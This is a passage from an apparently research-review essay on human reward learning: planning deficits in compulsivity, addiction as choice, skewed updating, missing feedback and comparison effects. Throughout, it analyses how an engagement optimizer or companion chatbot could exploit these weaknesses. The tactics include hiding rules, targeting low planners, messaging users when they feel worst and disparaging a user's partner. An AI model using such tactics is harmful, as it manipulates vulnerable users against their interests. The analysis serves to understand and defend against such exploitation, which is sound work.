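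rocket A = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46

rocket B = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

The two strategies lead to different choices only after rare trips:

| Last trip | Treasure? | Model-free learner's next choice | Planner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Yes | Same rocket | Same rocket |
| Common | No | Other rocket | Other rocket |
| Rare | Yes | Same rocket | Other rocket |
| Rare | No | Other rocket | Same rocket |

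A player's planning score measures how much more finding treasure raises their chance of repeating a choice after a common trip than after a rare one. For example, after common trips a player might repeat 80% of the choices that led to treasure and 60% of those that didn't. After rare trips, those figures might be 70% and 65%. Treasure then adds 20 percentage points after common trips and 5 after rare ones, a difference of 15. A purely model-free learner would show no difference. Most people fall between purely model-free and purely model-based learning.

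A similar situation arises when a user taps a notification about one thing and the app happens to open on an excellent clip from an unrelated channel. A planner looks up the channel, while a model-free learner becomes more inclined to tap notifications.

### Who plans less

In *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016) gave the task to 548 people on Mechanical Turk, then asked about their psychiatric symptoms. Planning was 14% lower for each standard deviation increase in obsessive-compulsive symptoms. Depression and anxiety made no detectable difference.

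They then repeated the study with 1,413 new people and nine questionnaires. People who planned less reported more symptoms of eating disorders, alcohol addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and more impulsivity, but not more depression, apathy or either of the two kinds of anxiety measured. Because the questionnaires overlap a good deal, the researchers grouped all 209 questions by how similarly people answered them. This produced three groups: anxious depression, social withdrawal, and compulsive behaviour with intrusive thought. Planning was 17% lower for each standard deviation increase in compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought. Neither of the other two groups predicted lower planning. The analysis adjusted for age, gender and IQ.

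Compulsive people differed from others only in making less use of the rockets' usual destinations. Their model-free scores, which measure learning from rewards alone, were ordinary.

The link is weaker than the percentages make it seem. *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology* (Fox, Teckentrup and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets covering 4,990 people. The same compulsive dimension predicted lower planning in every dataset, but it accounted for only about 1.4% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.12.

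The link also appears in patients, although it does not follow their diagnoses. In *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity*, Gillan, Kalanthroff and colleagues (2019) tested 285 people diagnosed by interview with obsessive-compulsive disorder, generalized anxiety disorder or both. Patients who reported more compulsive behaviour planned less (p = 0.003). A diagnosis of obsessive-compulsive disorder did not predict planning (p = 0.18), and its contribution fell to almost nothing once the analysis included self-reported compulsivity. Obsessive thoughts did not predict planning either.

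All the participants were patients, so the study compared people with different disorders and had no healthy comparison group. The more compulsive patients also did worse on a test of abstract reasoning and on most measures of a card-sorting test of flexibility, so their planning scores may reflect a wider difficulty with demanding tasks. General ability is unlikely to explain the whole link between planning and compulsion, since the link remained when the 2016 study controlled for IQ.

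To find out where planning breaks down, Seow and colleagues recorded brain activity in 192 people as they played. A player who knows where the rockets usually go should find a rare trip surprising and take longer to choose an alien. Participants took about 0.09 seconds longer on average, and the best planners slowed down most. Compulsive people slowed down less, and the researchers found the same pattern in data from the 1,413 people tested in 2016.

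Alpha, a brain rhythm that weakens during mental effort, weakened more after rare trips than after common ones. This difference, too, was smaller in compulsive people. But a brief brain response to unlikely events showed no link to compulsivity. Seow and colleagues suggest that compulsive people have a less accurate mental model of how their actions lead to later situations. Compulsive people also showed less brain activity associated with self-control when choosing a rocket, so failing to use the model may add to the problem.

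### When misunderstanding looks like a failure to plan

People may also have a poor mental model of the game because nobody explained it well. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare came across this problem by accident, as they describe in their blog post *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* They had designed a version of the task to study habits, and found that rewards sometimes had a negative effect on players' choices. Neither planning nor model-free learning could explain this, so they suspected that the players had misunderstood the game.

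Feher da Silva and Hare replaced the abstract symbols and percentages in the instructions with a story in which each event had a physical cause. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women*, a 2023 study that adapted their instructions, describes a tale about magic carpets that covers every element of the game. Feher da Silva and Hare expected the story to reduce confusion, but it also removed all evidence of model-free learning, which they had not expected.

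*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2020) used simulations to show that a pure planner with a false model of the game can appear to be partly model-free. Suppose a player believes that each rocket has its own luck, which makes the aliens more generous wherever it lands. After finding treasure on a rare trip with rocket A, this player sensibly takes rocket A again. The player is planning, but the choice is scored as model-free. The paper also reported evidence that many people misunderstand the task in important ways.

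This objection applies to the research on compulsion. Compulsive people may simply be more likely to misunderstand a confusing game, and the slower reactions that Seow and colleagues measured would fit that explanation too. Players in the 2016 study had to pass a three-question test on the rules before they started. The test would have caught people who had missed the basic rules, but not people who knew them and had also formed a false belief about the game.

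The score can also mislead when players understand the task. In simulations, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that a player can pass for a planner by following a fixed rule, such as taking rocket B whenever the last treasure came from the blue planet. Brands, Mathar and Peters (2025), in *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration*, found that models explained people's choices better if they also included tendencies to repeat earlier choices and to explore. Nor does a low score mean that someone cannot plan. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) reports that a two-step task detected no planning in patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe or in people without that damage, while a richer board game showed clear differences between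 the two groups.

### What people do when nobody explains the rules

In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) told players almost nothing about the task. Players saw four circles, used arrow keys to select whichever ones lit up, and sometimes won a coin. They had to discover that each of the two central circles led to a particular side circle 80% of the time, and that coins were more common on one side for a while and then on the other.

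Only 10 of 67 healthy volunteers were detectably planning in their third session of 300 trials. The researchers then explained the rules to 41 of the others, and 21 of them planned in the next session. Only 1 of 16 who received no explanation did. Time pressure was not the main reason so few people planned, because in a slower version of the game only 3 of 20 people planned by the third session.

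These results are hard to explain by false models alone. Rewards made players repeat their previous choice from the start, before they had much chance to form a detailed theory of the game. Feher da Silva and Hare's simulated muddled planners also reacted differently to common and rare events, but these players showed no clear sign of this in the first session. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that people do use model-free learning in unfamiliar situations. They accept that this is only indirect evidence about the original task, whose players hear the rules in advance.

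Even in the first session, players pressed the next key about 0.12 seconds faster after a common event than after a rare one. They had learned to prepare for what usually came next but weren't yet using this knowledge to make choices. Slowing down after a rare event therefore does not prove that someone plans.

The study also included 46 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who were worse than the healthy volunteers at learning to plan from experience. But after the researchers explained the rules, 15 of the 41 who had not been planning began to, and the explanation increased planning by a similar amount in both groups. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between them.

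Despite the criticism, compulsive people reliably score slightly lower on the task, but it is unclear from the score whether they are less inclined to plan, have a vaguer picture of the game or misunderstand it. A stronger conclusion is that people in general often let the latest reward guide their choices when nobody has told them how a system works, even if the system is simple.

The reason for a mistake may not matter much to an optimizer. A user may return to notifications after a lucky clip because of model-free learning or because they wrongly believe that notifications lead to better clips. In both cases, a reward has strengthened an action that did little to produce it. A good explanation reduced both kinds of mistake in these experiments, so disclosure would be a useful condition in any test for this weakness.

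### Addiction as a choice

A person can also develop an addiction while planning well. *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (Hogarth, 2020) compares three theories of why people keep taking a drug that harms them. In habit theory, repeated use links a situation to drug-seeking so strongly that the situation triggers the behaviour without any thought of what the drug is worth. In compulsion theory, this link eventually becomes so fixed that experiencing the harm no longer weakens it. Hogarth favours a third theory, in which people choose the drug because they expect it to be worth more than the alternatives, especially when they feel bad.

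Suppose someone values an evening of drinking at 5 and dinner with a friend at 6, so they ordinarily go to dinner. After a miserable day, the relief alcohol brings raises the value of drinking to 8, so they drink. They have correctly worked out what each option would bring that evening, but distress has briefly made drinking worth more to them than an aim they hold for the rest of the week.

*Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards* (Hogarth and Field, 2020) reviewed 27 studies in which drug users chose repeatedly between a drug and another reward, usually by picking pictures or earning points. In all 27, people who were more dependent chose the drug more often. In the seven studies that tested drug-related cues, the cues made people choose the drug more, but the effect was no larger in those who were more dependent. Four of the 27 studies reduced the drug's value, for example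 by letting smokers smoke until they wanted no more. None of the four found the insensitivity to this change that habit theory predicts in more dependent people.

Low mood had a clearer effect. In eight of ten studies, experimentally lowering people's mood increased drug choice more among those who said they used the drug to cope with bad feelings.

The result from all 27 studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them measured dependence mainly by how often people used the drug. Frequent users can be expected to choose a drug more often in a laboratory, and a habit could produce the same result. Many of the participants were also students who drank or smoked, and severe addiction may work differently. Still, habit theory does not easily explain the experiments that changed the drug's value or the failed attempts to train habits in healthy people. *Goal-directed behavior and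 hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) found that, among people with alcohol problems, those with a more severe disorder did not plan less in the two-step task.

Researchers still disagree about whether compulsion explains addiction. *Does compulsion explain addiction?* (Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues, 2024) argues that a definition of compulsion taken from animal experiments does not match what clinicians see in people. Ersche's reply, *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction* (2024), objects that Heinz and colleagues list the differences between addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder but leave out the similarities. Heinz and colleagues returned to the dispute in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change* (2025).

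Recent evidence from daily life, including phone use, offers some support for the habit side. *Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity* (Teckentrup, Fox and colleagues, 2026) followed 179 people. Of these, 64 were tracking compulsive phone-checking, and the others had eating compulsions or compulsions such as checking locks and cleaning. Three times a day for six weeks, participants rated their behaviour and feelings over the previous two hours. Compulsive behaviour was most strongly linked to feeling an urge. This link was three times as strong as the link to distressing, repetitive thoughts and four times as strong as the link to anxiety. Urges also weakly predicted compulsive behaviour at the next rating, five hours later, while distressing thoughts did not.

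Teckentrup and colleagues think a habit-like process may explain this pattern, which was similar for all three kinds of compulsion. The weak link with anxiety fits poorly with the view that people act compulsively to relieve distress. But the ratings don't show whether a person who reports an urge to check their phone is responding automatically to a cue or expects something good from checking.

The theories suggest different strategies to an optimizer. If habit theory is right, the optimizer should make the action easy to repeat in a stable setting and discourage planning. If Hogarth is right, planning is no obstacle, and the optimizer should make its product more valuable than whatever else the person could do and reach them when they feel worst. A companion chatbot scored on conversation length might learn that a user talks longest after an argument with their partner, and send its messages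 then. It could also lower the value of the alternatives, for example by dwelling on how badly the partner behaved.

Explaining the rules would do little to protect this user, who may already know that the chatbot will comfort them tonight. Better alternatives should help more. Regier and Redish's prizes for drug-free urine samples work partly by giving patients something concrete to choose instead of the drug.

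### How an optimizer could weaken planning

An optimizer that did rely on people's weak planning could start by hiding its rules, since most volunteers who had to discover the rules themselves never used them. Changing the rules would work even better. In another version of the circle game, 42 people played while the central circles occasionally swapped destinations. Most players never worked this out, and even explaining it to them did not noticeably increase their planning. A company that retrains its recommendation system every week and never describes how it works puts users in a similar position, even if no one intends to confuse them.

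It could then make planning unrewarding. Akam and colleagues simulated players with the best possible settings on the original two-step task. A planner won on 55.7% of trials and a model-free learner on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice. When they simplified the task by making the trips more reliable and widening the gap between the good planet and the bad one, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

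A short formula shows why planning paid so little in the original version:

advantage of the better rocket = (chance of a common trip − chance of a rare trip) × difference between the planets

In the worked trial, the advantage of choosing the better rocket was (0.7 − 0.3) × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.08, so even a perfect planner gained little. In the simplified task, the trips were 80% reliable and the chances of treasure were 0.8 and 0.2, so the advantage was (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.36. An app could shrink the advantage by making it harder to predict where a tap leads, or by making everything it shows about equally good.

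Making planning useless inside an app would not by itself harm users, who would lose nothing by giving it up there and would save some effort. They would be worse off only if they also stopped planning where it helps, such as when deciding whether to open the app. It could also work against the optimizer, because people may lose interest in an app where their choices make no difference.

The optimizer could also pick out the people who plan least, without using a questionnaire. Whenever good content reached someone by an unusual route, it could record whether they went back to that route or to the content's usual source. Seow and colleagues obtained a fairly consistent planning score from 150 trials per person, and an app may record that many choices in a few days. Most of those choices would be less informative than a trial in a designed game, but there would be many more of them.

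A program could also time its attempts to exploit people. Teckentrup and colleagues used the time people took between questions to estimate how quickly they were thinking, and found that compulsive behaviour was slightly more common when thinking was slower. An app might be able to make a similar estimate by timing its users' taps, without asking them anything.

Finally, the optimizer would reward whichever action raised its own score. If its score rose when people responded to notifications, it could show them an excellent clip just after they tapped one, even if they could have found the clip more easily elsewhere. The adversary in the two-square game exploited players in a related way, by controlling the rewards they saw after each choice.

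Selecting people who plan little would pick out few who are compulsive. The correlation is −0.12, so if both traits follow a bell curve, about 14% of people in the lowest tenth for planning would also be in the highest tenth for compulsivity, compared with 10% by chance. A program searching for users who could not stop would find them more easily from their usage, such as repeated sessions in the middle of the night.

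### Whether an environment can change how much people plan

Making planning unrewarding works best if people then also plan less in situations where planning would help. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, tested something close to this on 140 students. Each trial offered one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flew to a red planet and the other to a purple planet, where an alien gave points. A planner who learns that the purple planet yields many points chooses the ship that goes there, whichever pair is offered. A model-free learner has to learn the value of each of the four ships separately.

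For the first 125 trials, half the students saw the same pair as on the previous trial 80% of the time, and the other half saw a different pair 80% of the time. The researchers didn't tell the students about this difference. Planning helps most when the pairs change, because the player then has to use what they just learned about one ship to choose between two others. In simulations, players who planned more earned more when the pairs usually changed, but not detectably more when the pairs usually repeated.

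Both groups then played 125 trials in which the pair changed half the time. Held and colleagues estimated how much each student relied on planning, using a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

value of a ship = *w* × planned value + (1 − *w*) × stored value

The weight on planning averaged 0.79 in students who had mostly seen changing pairs and 0.67 in those who had mostly seen repeats. Suppose a ship leads to a planet that now pays 7 points, but the student's stored value for the ship is still 3. A student with a weight of 0.79 would value the ship at 6.2, and one with a weight of 0.67 would value it at 5.7. The first student would be slightly more likely to choose the ship, but both would rely mostly on planning.

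The students seem to have carried a way of choosing from one environment into another, but the evidence is weak. The groups differed in the weights from the fitted model, but a more direct analysis of the students' choices found no difference. No group saw an even mix from the start, so the experiment cannot show whether repetition reduced planning or change increased it. The second phase also came immediately after the first and lasted only a few minutes.

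If repetition does reduce planning, an app could discourage planning by always opening on the same screen with the same large button. The same finding could help people who want to plan more. Held and colleagues suggest that a supermarket could move its products around to prompt customers to think about what they want. Occasionally changing an app's layout might do the same, although an optimizer scored on visits would probably reject a change that made people hesitate.

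### Weak planning as cause or symptom

None of the studies of compulsion shows that weak planning causes it. Intrusive thoughts might distract someone during the game, and poor sleep could make a person plan less and also check their phone more. Some people may also have little interest in the task. In the 2016 study, people who agreed with statements such as "I do not like puzzles" tended to plan less, which Gillan and colleagues attributed to motivation.

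Older people in that study planned less than younger ones but reported fewer symptoms on all nine questionnaires, which is another reason to doubt that weak planning is enough to make people compulsive. Weak planning may still contribute in some people, perhaps in combination with a strong urge or frequent cues. To find out, researchers would have to improve people's planning and see whether their compulsive behaviour declined.

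Even if the link between reduced planning and compulsion is causal, that would not show that any program uses it. Nobody has shown that a deployed system identifies people who plan little or changes its rules to keep them from planning.

### Evidence level

The effect of explanations on planning reaches level 2 because Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues compared people who received an explanation with people who did not. The effect of the environment also reaches level 2, but it rests on one experiment whose two main analyses gave conflicting results. The effect of low mood on drug choice reaches level 2 as well, with more consistent evidence.

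The link between planning and compulsion doesn't reach level 2, regardless of sample size, because researchers only compared people who already differed. The complete exploit, in which an optimizer hides its rules, makes planning unrewarding and selects the people who plan least, remains at level 1 because experiments support some of its parts but no program has combined them.

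## Skewed updating from good news, missing feedback and comparison

Whether people plan or repeat what worked before, they rely on estimates of what each option is worth, and those estimates can be systematically wrong. Many experiments suggest that people learn more from outcomes that favour their choice than from outcomes that count against it. They usually see only the outcome of the option they chose, so they may never discover that they misjudged another. They also judge an option partly by the alternatives it appeared with, so one that appeared with worse options can later seem better than it is.

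### Two learning rates instead of one

The basic learning rule uses the same learning rate for good and bad surprises. A common variant uses two:

after a better outcome than expected: new expectation = old expectation + gain rate × (reward − old expectation)

after a worse outcome than expected: new expectation = old expectation + loss rate × (reward − old expectation)

Take again the app that gives a reward worth 1 on a random half of visits, and suppose the user has a gain rate of 0.3 and a loss rate of 0.1. At an expectation of 0.5, a good visit adds 0.15 and a bad one subtracts only 0.05, so the expectation tends to rise. It levels off at the value *V* where the two effects balance:

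0.5 × 0.3 × (1 − *V*) = 0.5 × 0.1 × *V*

This gives *V* = 0.75, so the user overestimates the app by 50%, and further visits don't correct the error. If the app gave 0.5 on every visit, the user's estimate would still settle at 0.5. With two rates, unpredictable rewards can therefore seem better than steady ones with the same average.

| Share of visits that pay 1 | Learned value with one rate | Learned value with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 |
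|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The same rates can make a losing bet look attractive. If a bet wins 1 on 30% of tries and loses 1 on the rest, it loses 0.4 per try on average, but its learned value settles at about +0.13.

Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, estimated separate learning rates for gains and losses in 50 people who chose repeatedly between two symbols. Each symbol paid €0.50 either 25% or 75% of the time and otherwise nothing. The gain rate averaged 0.36 and the loss rate 0.22. In a second experiment, 35 people lost €0.50 when they didn't win, and the rates were 0.45 and 0.18. Someone with those rates would value a symbol that won and lost equally often at about €0.21, although it was worth nothing on average.

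The averages combine two groups. A single learning rate explained the choices of half the people in the first experiment better than separate rates for good and bad news did. The other half hardly learned from disappointment, with average rates of 0.27 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.04 for worse-than-expected ones. When both symbols paid only 25% of the time, this second group stuck more firmly to one of them than the first group did, but they were no worse at finding the better symbol when there was one.

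*The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* (Palminteri and Lebreton, 2022) reports the same asymmetry across tasks and species. It seems to favour people's own choices rather than good news in general. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, people also saw what the option they hadn't chosen would have paid, and they learned more from its bad outcomes than from its good ones. Those with a stronger bias did worse when the good and bad options swapped places. *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* reports four experiments in which the bias appeared when people chose freely but not when the experimenters chose for them.

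To use this, an optimizer would have to control how much outcomes vary and let the user choose. A video app could mix excellent and dull clips behind thumbnails that people pick themselves. Playing the next clip automatically might work less well, since the user has not chosen it. The app would need no more good clips than before, but every dull one would give the user a reason to leave.

### Mistakes that nobody corrects

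A bad early experience makes people stop trying something, so they miss the later experiences that would have changed their minds. In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March described this as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on one again, hot or cold.

Suppose a social media app has a main feed that is always worth 0.4 to a user and a separate feed of friends' posts that is worth 1 on half of visits and 0 on the rest. The user starts by expecting 0.5 from the friends' feed, which is its true average, and updates at a learning rate of 0.3 after good and bad visits alike. A bad first visit lowers the expectation to 0.35, so the user returns to the main feed and learns nothing more about the friends' feed. Half of such users would abandon the better feed after one visit, and 62.5% would do so within three visits.

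A lucky start does less lasting damage than an unlucky one, because the user comes back and later visits correct the expectation. The remaining errors are therefore mostly underestimates of things people no longer try.

Skewed updating would partly protect against this. With a gain rate of 0.3 and a loss rate of 0.1, a user's expectation would fall below 0.4 only after three bad visits in a row, so 12.5% of users would leave within three visits. People who learn little from disappointment overvalue what they already use, but they also give new things a longer trial.

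*Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* tested how much missing feedback matters when an option gets better or worse over time. Some people saw only the outcome of their own choice, while others saw the outcomes of both options. The figures show how often people chose the better option in the second part of the game.

| What happened to the changing option | Saw only their own outcome | Saw both outcomes |
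|---|---|---|
| It got better | 44% | 52% |
| It got worse | 67% | 64% |

Seeing both outcomes helped people notice an improvement they would otherwise have missed. But they still adapted less well to an improvement than to a decline, so missing feedback was not the only cause of the difference. Because the experiment used gradual change, it tested the hot stove effect less directly than an experiment that gives people an unlucky start with an option that stays the same.

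To steer people away from an option, an optimizer would have to control the first few outcomes they got from it, and later not show them what they were missing. It could do this with a friends' feed, a privacy setting or a cheaper subscription, but not with a rival app or a walk in the park. If the main feed keeps people in the app longer, a program scored on time spent might end up making the friends' feed start badly. The adversary in the two-square game also relied on missing feedback, by hiding rewards on the side people were not choosing.

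The effect can also hurt the optimizer, because a new user who has a dull first session may never return. This favors showing the best content early, whatever the program does afterwards. An operator who wanted to protect users could switch them to the friends' feed for a week, which would give them enough visits to judge it. Telling them what they had missed might help less, because people were slow to move to an improving option even when they could see it.

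### Winning against poor rivals

People also seem to learn how good an option is compared with the others on offer. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018), 60 people learned about four fixed pairs of symbols. In one pair, the better symbol won €1 on 75% of tries and the worse one on 25%. Another pair had the same odds but a 10-cent prize, and the other two involved losses of the same sizes. Afterwards, people chose between symbols from different pairs without seeing the results.

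| Symbol | Average winnings per try | How often people chose it in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents on 75% of tries | 7.5 cents | 71% |
| €1 on 25% of tries | 25 cents | 41% |

These percentages cover all the pairings in which each symbol appeared. When the two symbols were paired with each other, people also tended to prefer the 10-cent one, although the other was worth more than three times as much.

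The model that fitted best combined two scales. On the relative scale, winning the prize counts as 1 whether it is €1 or 10 cents, and on the absolute scale it counts as its amount in euros. For the winning pairs:

learned reward = *w* × relative reward + (1 − *w*) × amount in euros

With a weight *w* of 0.5, the 10-cent symbol is worth 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.075 = 0.41, and the €1 symbol is worth 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25. Any weight above about 0.26 reverses the correct order.

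Relative learning helps people make good choices when the stakes are small. In *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, 561 people from several countries chose the better option about 80% of the time, whether its average advantage was 5 or 0.5. The error appears when they apply what they learned to a new comparison.

Explaining the rules might not help here, although it helped many people plan in the circle game. In the experiments by Bavard and colleagues, people who understood the structure of the task better relied more on relative value, and so did people who received more information about outcomes.

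An optimizer would have to control which options appear together, as a shopping app does. It could show its own brand beside shoddy products until customers were used to choosing it, then place it beside a better product at the same price. Customers could learn from trying the better product that they had overvalued the brand because its earlier rivals were poor, but their preference for the brand might keep them from getting that feedback. The method should work less well for products whose quality people can judge from a description.

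### Repetition as a rival explanation

People also choose an option more often when its alternatives are poor, and that repetition alone might explain why they prefer it later. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel tested this in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (2025), using nine new tasks and six older datasets, including both from Bavard and colleagues.

In one group of tasks, two symbols were rewarded equally often, usually about 70% of the time. During training, one was paired with an alternative that was rewarded nearly as often, and the other with a much worse alternative. When 94 people first chose between the two symbols, 73% picked the one that had been paired with the much worse alternative. They had also chosen that symbol more often during training. Wagner and colleagues then changed the training for another 49 people, who saw the closely matched pair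 50 times and the other pair 30 times. Only 29% of this group chose the symbol that had been paired with the worse alternative. The difference between the two alternatives was smaller in this version, which may have weakened the original preference but cannot easily explain a reversal.

A model that combined ordinary reward learning with a tendency to repeat choices explained 15 datasets better than the relative-value models tested. People also gave higher ratings to options they had chosen more often. But Nebe and colleagues controlled how often people chose each option and found no such effect on liking, so something other than repeated choice may explain the higher ratings.

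Early outcomes mattered too. In a task where one symbol gave a reward 76% of the time and another 60%, 83% of 29 people preferred the better one when the two were first paired. When misleading early results had made the better symbol harder to identify in training, only 50% of 30 people preferred it. These people saw the outcomes of both options in every pair, so a bad start can have a lasting effect even when no feedback is missing.

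*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* offers a third explanation, in which people give themselves a private reward for getting the best result available. Avoiding a loss can then feel like a success. In one of its experiments, 75 participants chose between the better option from a losing pair and the worse option from a winning pair, and they made the correct choice only 40% of the time.

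All three explanations imply a similar strategy for an optimizer, which is to let its favoured option win often against weak competition. They imply different strategies when the optimizer can't control the competition. If repetition is the cause, showing the option more often would be enough.

### How repetition can look like skewed learning

The tendency to repeat choices is also the main challenge to the idea of two learning rates. Someone who chooses a symbol, wins nothing and chooses it again may have learned little from the disappointment, or may have learned from it normally but tend to repeat choices anyway. Neither of the two models that Lefebvre and colleagues compared had a term for repetition, so some of it would have appeared as a difference between the learning rates.

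Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, ran an online experiment in which 143 people saw only the outcomes of the options they chose. Using a model with two learning rates and no tendency to repeat choices, they found a clear bias towards good outcomes. The bias disappeared when they added a gradually building tendency to repeat choices (p = 0.59). It also disappeared in another condition, where people saw the outcomes of both options. The bias remained in only one of two older datasets.

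A larger reanalysis, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2022), gave the original claim more support. It combined nine experiments with 363 people in total. Accounting for people's tendency to repeat their choices made the estimated bias smaller, but the bias remained in most of the experiments and in the combined data.

That result relies on the assumption that fitting a model with both processes can tell them apart. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, checked this by simulating learners who repeated choices but learned equally from good and bad outcomes. They ran 1,001 simulations based on each participant from ten published experiments. Fitting the combined model still produced a false bias for nearly all ten experiments. One reason is that each person makes too few choices to separate the processes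 cleanly. Another is that the usual fitting method favours small repetition effects, so the remaining repetition is counted as skewed learning.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues then tested whether the bias in the real data exceeded this false one. Some of the published findings failed the test, but the studies taken together still showed a significant bias. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2025) likewise describes both processes as detectable in people.

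Changes in learning rates over time also complicate the estimates. In *Learning From Success or Failure?*, the difference between the two rates vanished in 225 people once the model allowed for such changes (p = 0.94). *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* notes that researchers have not agreed on the direction of the asymmetry. Some skew towards favourable outcomes probably exists, but the early estimates and the overvaluation calculated from them are likely to be too large.

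### What a running average leaves out

The experiment by Eckstein and colleagues challenges both the basic rule and the two-rate version, which each reduce everything a person has learned about an option to a single number. The freer update formula that barely improved predictions could have included two learning rates, but the version that fitted best was close to the basic rule.

This is evidence against a large skew in Eckstein and colleagues' four-option game, but it doesn't rule one out in other tasks. Payoffs in that game ranged from 1 to 100 points and kept drifting, while Lefebvre and colleagues used simple wins and failures with fixed odds. Eckstein and colleagues also fitted one model to everyone, so they might have missed a bias that only some people had.

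More information improved the predictions far more than a freer formula did:

| What the model could use when updating an option | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The latest reward and the option's old value | 60.8% |
| The same, plus the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| The latest reward and a flexible memory of earlier rewards | 68.3% |

All three models also tracked past choices separately, and the second and third could use more of that history too. The improvement in the second row fits the evidence that people judge an option partly by its alternatives. The third model, which had no running average to correct, predicted choices as well as a general-purpose neural network did. Its memory determined how strongly it responded to each new reward, and an unusual series of rewards could alter that response for several dozen trials.

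People also responded to trends in ways a running average cannot reproduce. Suppose someone with a learning rate of 0.5 expects 50 points from each of two options. One pays 40 and then 60, and the other pays 80 and then 60. By the basic rule, the first is now worth 52.5 and the second 62.5, so the person should prefer the second. But Eckstein and colleagues found that people were more likely to stay with an option whose reward had just risen than with one whose reward had fallen to the same level, as if they expected the trend to continue.

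An optimizer could use this by making one clip worse so that the next looked like an improvement. Training a program only on textbook learners would not reward this tactic. However, the finding covers only people who had already chosen the same option twice in a row. In an app, a weak clip might also drive people away before the next one played.

### Why a wrong equation may not protect people

An optimizer needs to know what people will do, and it can learn this without knowing why. Suppose two commuters choose each morning between an app that is worth 1 on half of mornings and 0 on the rest, and a book that is always worth 0.6. The first commuter has a learning rate of 0.3 after good mornings and 0.1 after dull ones, and so overvalues the app at 0.75. The second has a rate of 0.3 after both and correctly values the app at 0.5, but repetition adds 0.3 to its score. After a dull morning,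 the app scores 0.675 for the first commuter and 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65 for the second. Both open it again the next day, although the book is worth more on average.

A program that records visits receives the same data in both cases, and it can keep whatever brings each commuter back. Even if researchers proved that the first commuter's equation was wrong for most people, the behaviour that the program uses would remain. A richer memory could even give the program more to exploit, such as the order in which rewards arrive.

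The explanation matters more to someone trying to protect the commuters. If the operator made every visit worth a steady 0.5, the first commuter's valuation would eventually fall to 0.5, and they would choose the book. The second commuter would keep opening the app, because 0.5 plus the 0.3 from repetition is still more than the book's 0.6. A few weeks without the app might help the second commuter, because the repetition effect would fade, but the first would return still expecting 0.75. Collins's finding that a slow process strengthens choices regardless of feedback is one reason to take the second case seriously.

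Disproving the equation does not settle whether the behaviour holds up outside experiments with stakes of a few cents.

### Evidence levels

- **Skewed updating: level 2.** Controlled experiments support it, including some that compared free and forced choices, but repetition accounts for part of the apparent effect. No program has been shown to exploit unequal learning rates.
- **Missing feedback: level 3.** The trained adversary in the two-square game relied on it to steer people. The narrower hot stove effect, in which a bad start makes people abandon a good option, reaches only level 2, and the experiment on changing options supports it indirectly.
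- **Learning by comparison: level 2.** Several experiments found that people preferred worse options after learning about them in separate pairs. Researchers disagree about whether relative value, repetition or a private sense of success causes this, and they chose the pairs themselves rather than leaving the choice to an optimizer.

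## Approval and companionship as rewards

Most experiments on skewed updating rewarded people with coins or points. In daily life, many rewards come from other people, as praise, attention or agreement. A social media app influences how much approval each user receives, and a chatbot can supply it directly at any hour.

People can learn from approval in two ways. It is pleasant, so they may repeat whatever earned it and return to whoever gave it. A friend's agreement is also evidence that a plan is sound. Approval from a partner who agrees with everything is still pleasant, but it is not evidence that the plan is sound.

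### Likes and the timing of posts

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested whether likes work as rewards. They analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people, about half of them on Instagram and the rest on three forums about fashion and gardening.

Their model predicts how long someone waits before posting again. Posting twice in quick succession takes effort, but waiting means missing out on likes. A simplified version weighs the two:

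cost of waiting = (effort ÷ days waited) + (likes per day × days waited)

The best wait between posts, in days, is the square root of the ratio of effort to likes per day. With an effort of 40, the best wait is two days at 10 likes a day and one day at 40. People in the model use prediction errors to learn how many likes to expect, so an unexpectedly popular post should make them post again sooner.

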